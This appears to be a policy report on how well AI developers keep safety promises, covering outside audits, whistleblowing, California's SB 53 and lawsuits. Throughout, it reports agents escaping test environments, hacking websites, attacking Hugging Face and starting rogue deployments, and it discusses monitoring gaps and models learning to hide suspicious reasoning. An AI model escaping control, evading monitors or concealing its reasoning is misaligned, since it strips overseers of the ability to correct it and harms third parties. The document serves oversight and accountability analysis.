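Delayed releases could be stronger examples, but the stated reasons come from the companies, and a product may be late for several reasons at once. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework sets strict conditions for models at that level. Google said in a 2025 product announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that it was taking extra time to test the safety of a reasoning mode called Deep Think. Both delays are consistent with the companies' frameworks. With Anthropic's classifiers, outsiders can at least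 confirm that the safeguard exists and inconveniences customers.

### Why the cases give no rate

Five of these six cases involve some kind of failure, but they do not show how often AI companies break their promises, because they are not a random sample. They are known because a company confessed, a document leaked, former employees talked, or someone outside was watching for a deadline.

| Case | What brought it to light | Time until the public knew | Verdict |
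|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing filters | The company's own report | About 15 months after the gap opened | Breach through error |
| Google's model card | Journalists | About two weeks after the launch | Delay; breach disputed |
| xAI's framework | A watchdog group | A few days after the deadline | Breach of its own deadline, later made good |
| OpenAI's computing power | Former staff and unnamed sources | About ten months after the promise | Probable breach |
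| Meta's chatbot rules | A leaked document | Unknown | Contradiction clear; breach of a dated promise disputed |
| Anthropic's early safeguards | The company's own report | At launch | Kept, except on contractor platforms |

Outsiders could see that Google and xAI had not kept their promises on time, because both had promised to publish something. The failures inside companies took much longer to emerge and might never have become public. Other internal failures probably remain undiscovered. Anthropic wrote that finding the missing filters made it think it was more likely to have similar undiscovered problems.

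One disclosure can also lead to another, so cases tend to become known in clusters. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own tests, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found similar incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to Zvi, 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access, and three of them led to the hacking of real websites. A chart of known incidents would show a sudden rise that July because of the new review, though some of the incidents had happened in the spring.

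The number of breaches on record depends on how many a company commits and on what share of them becomes public:

known breaches = actual breaches × share that becomes public

Suppose one company commits ten breaches and half of them become public, while another commits 50 and only 4% become public. The public record would include five breaches by the first company and two by the second. Someone who compared those totals would trust the second company more, even though it committed five times as many breaches.

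In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls on the policy's history page. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. The company had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A strict reader would count four lapses followed by a looser rule, but a company that never checked its own compliance would have had no shortfalls to list.

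Scorecards tend to err in the opposite direction from collections of cases. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes the gap between the best and worst companies in the Future of Life Institute's index partly to how little the weaker ones disclosed. A company that doesn't disclose its practices scores lower in such an index but stays out of a collection of cases. Anthropic had the highest grade in the institute's 2026 index and appears in two of the six cases here, both partly because of how much it publishes.

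Companies that disclose their failures can attract bad publicity. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI investigated and announced changes to its testing and monitoring. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI then gave outside researchers access to more information, and their findings put the attack back in the news. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to say less.

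Self-reports deserve some credit for this reason, but they are still selective. Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report's misalignment section, and published the review. According to the review, the company had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version. The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. The report slightly improved Zvi's opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

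To estimate how often companies keep their promises, researchers need to list the promises and check every one, whether or not anybody has complained. They can do this for the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, because anyone can look for the document. By METR's count, 60% of the signatories had published one by December 2025. Nobody outside the companies can yet make the same count for promises about filters, computing budgets or internal rules.

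## What outside inspectors and insiders report

Only employees and outsiders who are given access can check a company's promises about what it does internally. Since 2025, Anthropic has let the non-profit evaluator METR read unpublished versions of its risk reports and question its staff.

In the first of these reviews, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. The company then revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).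 A reader of the published report would have had no way to prompt this second check. METR does not call the first answer dishonest, and probably nobody at Anthropic had checked carefully before giving it.

### What METR saw in 2025

Anthropic argued in its report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, sample data from safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds.

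METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions METR planned to rely on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability and knew of no unusual reason to distrust the test results. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, though a single interview is weak evidence for a long list of answers.

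METR had to take some information on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models. METR could not directly verify these estimates, which were relevant to whether Opus 4 could have made a sudden jump in ability.

The redactions were small, and METR thought they were reasonable. Because METR had read both the redacted and unredacted versions, it could tell the public that Anthropic had marked every cut. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a model with hidden motives, but it agreed that the risk was low. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic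 made no changes.

METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had written, on a subject Anthropic had chosen. During the same months, the filters against biological weapons were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The review did not address the filters because the report it assessed did not cover help for people trying to make such weapons. A careful, honest outside review can still miss a serious lapse in a related area.

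### A sound conclusion on poor evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

The next review, in May, was much harsher. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for its models, so the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR.

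METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

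METR agreed with the report's conclusion but called the published evidence for it inadequate, writing that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR wrote a second review to cover them.

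Anthropic complied with its policy, which required it to publish a report explaining the risks. An auditor checking only for required documents would have found no problem. But if a company can satisfy the requirement with reasoning that does not support its conclusion, the requirement protects the public less than it appears to. That would be a mild form of means–ends decoupling. Later evidence supported the conclusion in this case, but nobody could have counted on that when Anthropic published the report.

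### Public and private wording

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

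The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. That uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's policy can require outside review if the pace doubles. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

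Scorecards and comparisons of policy versions could not have revealed this difference, which became known only because someone who had read both texts was free to describe it.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants outside evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

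Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. According to Sizov (2026), who quotes the terms in Ukrainian for the site InternetUA, these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

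These terms improve on the 2025 review, but they leave Anthropic with considerable control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company decides whether a passage falls within one of the categories. If Anthropic applied a category too broadly, METR could object publicly but could not restore the passage.

In a large assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of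 the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions.

For this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it described in October, so the result is not a fair test of the new terms. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and someone worried about the pace of AI might welcome the redactions. But the same reason would also justify hiding figures that embarrass the company, and readers can't tell which kind of information was removed. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

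Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A similar check at OpenAI could help settle the dispute over its computing promise.

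### How independent the inspectors are

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's presence depends on Anthropic's consent.

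In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably require an auditor in METR's position to step aside.

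METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Within a year, METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, questioned the company's public wording and drew attention to the redactions, which an inspector that existed only for show would not have done. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and outsiders cannot know whether that risk has ever led it to soften a finding.

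Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the objection, but the concern about authority remains because METR, unlike the nuclear operators' inspectors, has no regulator backing it. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

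Giving inspectors close access also creates risks for the companies. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could still cite incidents like these when refusing a request for access, either out of real concern or as a pretext.

### Inspections at other companies

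For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running without permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

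In October 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps in coverage. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found weaknesses. Such gaps can be serious safety problems even when the company hasn't broken any promise.

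### Four levels of assurance

"Outside review" can mean anything from a week with selected documents to a permanent on-site team with unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. AAL-1 would be the baseline for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels depend on technical methods that are not ready yet.

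For Brundage and colleagues, an audit at every level means that outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They want audits to extend beyond released products to internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, the areas where scorecards had the least information. They also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", the danger Wijen identified in sustainability standards.

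METR's 2025 review used a set of supplied documents and a single interview, so it looks closest to the lower end of this scale. The October arrangement should rank higher because the inspectors stay in the building and can follow up on what they hear. But both depend on the company's cooperation, and an inspection can withstand deception only if it has ways to catch a company that only pretends to cooperate.

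Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to talk about auditing at all, because companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. This objection is strong against audits of whether a model is safe but weaker against audits of whether a company kept a promise, since an inspector can establish whether a filter was running without knowing how dangerous the model is.

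### What consent can hide

METR's clearest successes in these reviews involved mistakes that Anthropic helped to correct. When METR asked about the chain of thought, Anthropic investigated and reported a finding that weakened its own case. A company with something to hide could instead say it had found nothing, or decline the request on grounds of commercial secrecy, as companies often do for ordinary reasons.

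A small calculation shows how much depends on who chooses the evidence. Suppose that proof of a breach is in one of 100 records, and an inspector has time to read 20. If the inspector picks them at random from a complete list, the chance of finding the proof is:

20 ÷ 100 = 20%

If the company picks the 20 records and knows which one to leave out, the inspector has no chance of finding the breach. Whoever picks the records, the inspector could report examining 20 and finding no breach.

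Interviews have the same weakness when the company recruits the volunteers, because an employee who knows something damaging may not want to volunteer through their employer. Letting METR's team sit among the staff should help, since employees can then talk to the team without answering a formal call for volunteers.

The need for a company's consent is less of a problem when employees are hiding something from senior managers. If a product team skips a required test and conceals this, senior managers have good reason to want an inspector to find it. Voluntary inspection is therefore quite a good way to find errors and local rule-breaking, but a poor way to find what a company's leaders have decided to hide.

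### Employees who speak up

Insiders can report what they wrote or heard in meetings without having to request documents. Former staff helped expose the dispute over OpenAI's promise about computing power, and a leak revealed who at Meta had approved its chatbot rules.

Companies have whistleblowing policies to bring such knowledge out, but the existence of a policy is little evidence that employees dare to use it. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This could mean that nothing was wrong, that employees missed a problem, or that they noticed one and kept it to themselves.

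Employees at other companies also have some reason for caution, as the Future of Life Institute's criticism of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released most former employees from the restriction.

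In the latest dispute involving OpenAI, the company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

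Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose concerns it finds unwelcome. To judge this case, an outsider would need the messages, the rules in force when the researchers sent them, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by staff in other jobs. The public evidence does not establish decoupling, because the two sides disagree about what happened.

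The dismissals may still affect what inspectors learn. METR depends on employees to explain internal data and to mention things it did not know to ask about. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, cautious employees will say less if they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are part of their job and which could get them fired.

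## What laws, investigations and lawsuits bring to light

Outside evaluators such as METR see only what a company agrees to show them. A state attorney general can demand documents without the company's consent and ask a court to penalise the company. But courts act on breaches of law, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. A legislature can change that by requiring companies to follow their own safety policies. Without such a law, a regulator can still argue that a company deceived people by breaking its promises.

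### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. The law's main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Fortune, 2026). Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company sets its own thresholds.

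A California State Assembly analysis defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or expert-level help with a biological weapon. Under this narrow definition, the law mostly does not cover promises about fairness or about how a chatbot treats a distressed user.

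SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They generally have 15 days to report a loss of control or unauthorised access that causes harm, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office also receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. The California Legislature exempted both the reports and the summaries from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

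Late amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also exempted a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

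The attorney general enforces the law, and the penalty for a company that California Legislature analysts describe as failing "to comply with its own AI framework" depends on how serious the violation is. For the smallest company covered, the maximum is a tiny part of a year's revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

For the leading developers it is far smaller. The fine alone is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable model, but an enforcement case could still hurt because it would bring publicity and force the company to hand over records.

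New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies will find it harder to turn away these auditors than evaluators they invited themselves.

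Not all AI companies oppose such laws. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify all three.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, which had earlier caught xAI missing its deadline, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. According to the group, OpenAI published a framework in May that sorts models into risk tiers, but its later system cards did not give the models' tiers.

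OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing capability. A model at the lowest cyber tier offers help comparable to public resources, or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A model at the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

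OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section matching any of the four categories. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older document with different categories, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

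OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one.

OpenAI's framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a promise to give each new model a tier in each category. OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It promises that the system card or another document released with each model will give "details of these assessments", but doesn't mention tiers there.

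This wording helps OpenAI but may not be enough, because SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments they made under their framework and the results. A summary could meet that requirement without using the word "tier", but probably not if it left out a whole category of risk the company had assessed.

The omission matters less for cybersecurity, where readers can infer from the "critical" rating that Astra belongs in or near the top tier. For harmful manipulation, there was no tier to assign. The omission is most serious for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, and in July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

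OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which the company expanded six days after publication to explain the limits of its tests. If the card mentions no tiers, readers can't tell which one, if any, OpenAI thought the model had reached, though OpenAI could argue that the alignment section supplies the details it promised on loss of control.

A court would have to decide whether "where appropriate and practicable" allows OpenAI not to use its tiers, and whether an assessment under one framework can count as following another. It would also need to know what OpenAI did privately. If staff assigned tiers but left them out of the system cards, the dispute is about publication. If they never assessed the models for loss of control under the new framework, OpenAI skipped the safety work itself, which would be worse. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but an attorney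 general could find out by asking for the records.

Even the number of violations is debatable. Three releases could count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If each of the three tiered categories counted separately for each release, there would be nine violations and a maximum of $9 million.

OpenAI wrote both the framework and the system cards, so there is little of the usual difficulty in showing what managers knew. As with Politico's contract, the dispute is over what the promise covered. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot take that question to court under the law, and no court has yet answered it. California sued OpenAI two months later, but its complaint begins with the Hugging Face attack rather than the tiers.

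### When a broken promise is deception

US consumer protection law is much older than SB 53 and applies whether or not a company has a safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. States have similar laws.

The FTC has used this power to enforce promises that companies made voluntarily. In 2011 it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled and accepted a binding 20-year order on its conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a claim that it had broken the order. Because both cases were settled, no court ruled on whether Facebook had deceived anyone.

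This law is harder to apply to AI safety promises. Few consumers read a frontier safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, so a company could argue that breaching its framework did not affect their decisions. A company that openly drops a promise also may not have deceived anyone, unless it never meant to keep the promise.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer. In such an investigation, the FTC can obtain internal documents that are not available for any scorecard, but an investigation is not evidence that any company did wrong.

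On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

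Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The complaint accuses them of "falsely assuring users" that the product was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's office. Texas has also sued both, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

These suits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53 could. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But the suits are less closely connected to safety pledges. A general assurance that a product is safe can mislead people, but it doesn't commit a company to a particular test or safeguard, so it is hard to apply the four-part test for decoupling to it. Some of the states also want the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned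 with human values, which would create a new duty rather than enforce a promise the company had already made.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's case against OpenAI is about what the company told the public it did during testing. The state opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) from the California Attorney General's office. The state sued on 16 November.

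The California Attorney General's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

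If the state proves all this, it will have shown public assurances, contrary conduct and records of both, which make up most of a case of decoupling. Proving what OpenAI knew will be harder. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean OpenAI tolerated the escape, while missing them would be an error, like Anthropic's failure to notice that its filters were off on contractor platforms. The state will need internal messages or testimony to show which happened.

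According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also says OpenAI has obstructed its inquiries by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Legal powers therefore don't guarantee evidence, because a company can contest what it must hand over and the state may need a judge to settle the dispute.

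OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He objected that California's suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

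Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by arguing that the companies cannot control what they build. It quotes their own chief executives' warnings that AI could end in disaster.

| Proceeding | Begun | Connection with a safety promise | What exists so far |
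|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation of several AI companies | Summer 2026 | Not yet public | An inquiry |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Assurances that ChatGPT was safe | Allegations |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Assurances that ChatGPT was safe | Allegations |
| California's suit against OpenAI | November 2026 | Assurances about secure, monitored testing | Allegations, and some facts OpenAI has acknowledged |
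| Advocacy groups' suit against five developers | November 2026 | Slight; mainly about danger | Allegations |

California also has an earlier agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025, after investigating the company's restructuring plan for a year and a half, the state announced that it had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A concession to a regulator is harder for a company to change than its own framework, which it can rewrite at any time. But a promise to prioritise safety is about as vague as the vaguest White House commitments, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

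### What New York City's hiring law achieved

Courts have barely tested the new AI safety laws, but New York City has enforced an older transparency law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

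For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. These figures therefore do not mean that more than 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer that published nothing might have had no such tool, concluded that its tool was exempt, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was due.

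The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported higher ones. The tools may have been fair, but employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and those with worse results had good reason to decide that it did not. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

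Official enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few are likely to complain. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

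The counts of one and 17 differed because of how hard the reviewers looked, which supports Short and Toffel's finding that steady inspection makes self-regulation work better. For the same reason, if California reports few violations of SB 53 in the law's first years, companies may be following their frameworks, or the state may not be checking. SB 53 has an advantage over the city's law because a leading AI developer can't plausibly claim that it is too small to be covered. But the developer still has discretion over how it words its framework.

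### Whether liability rewards vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. If lawyers rewrite frameworks with this in mind, SB 53 could improve compliance with frameworks that commit companies to less.

A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how vague policy wording can protect a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so readers learned of it just as it determined whether the safeguards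 were required.

In July, outside experts disagreed about whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had crossed OpenAI's "critical" cyber threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes one who thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold worked.

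Neither dispute shows that legal liability caused the vagueness. OpenAI published that version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Stelling and colleagues found hedged commitments across the industry in frameworks that were still voluntary. Companies evidently have other reasons to hedge their commitments.

The newer framework is better evidence for the objection. OpenAI writes that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. This suggests that liability may lead a company to split its promises between two documents, with modest ones in the text that regulators enforce and ambitious ones in a text it hopes they won't enforce. It is also unclear whether California would accept that split. OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for it, since the laws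 define risks differently from its own framework.

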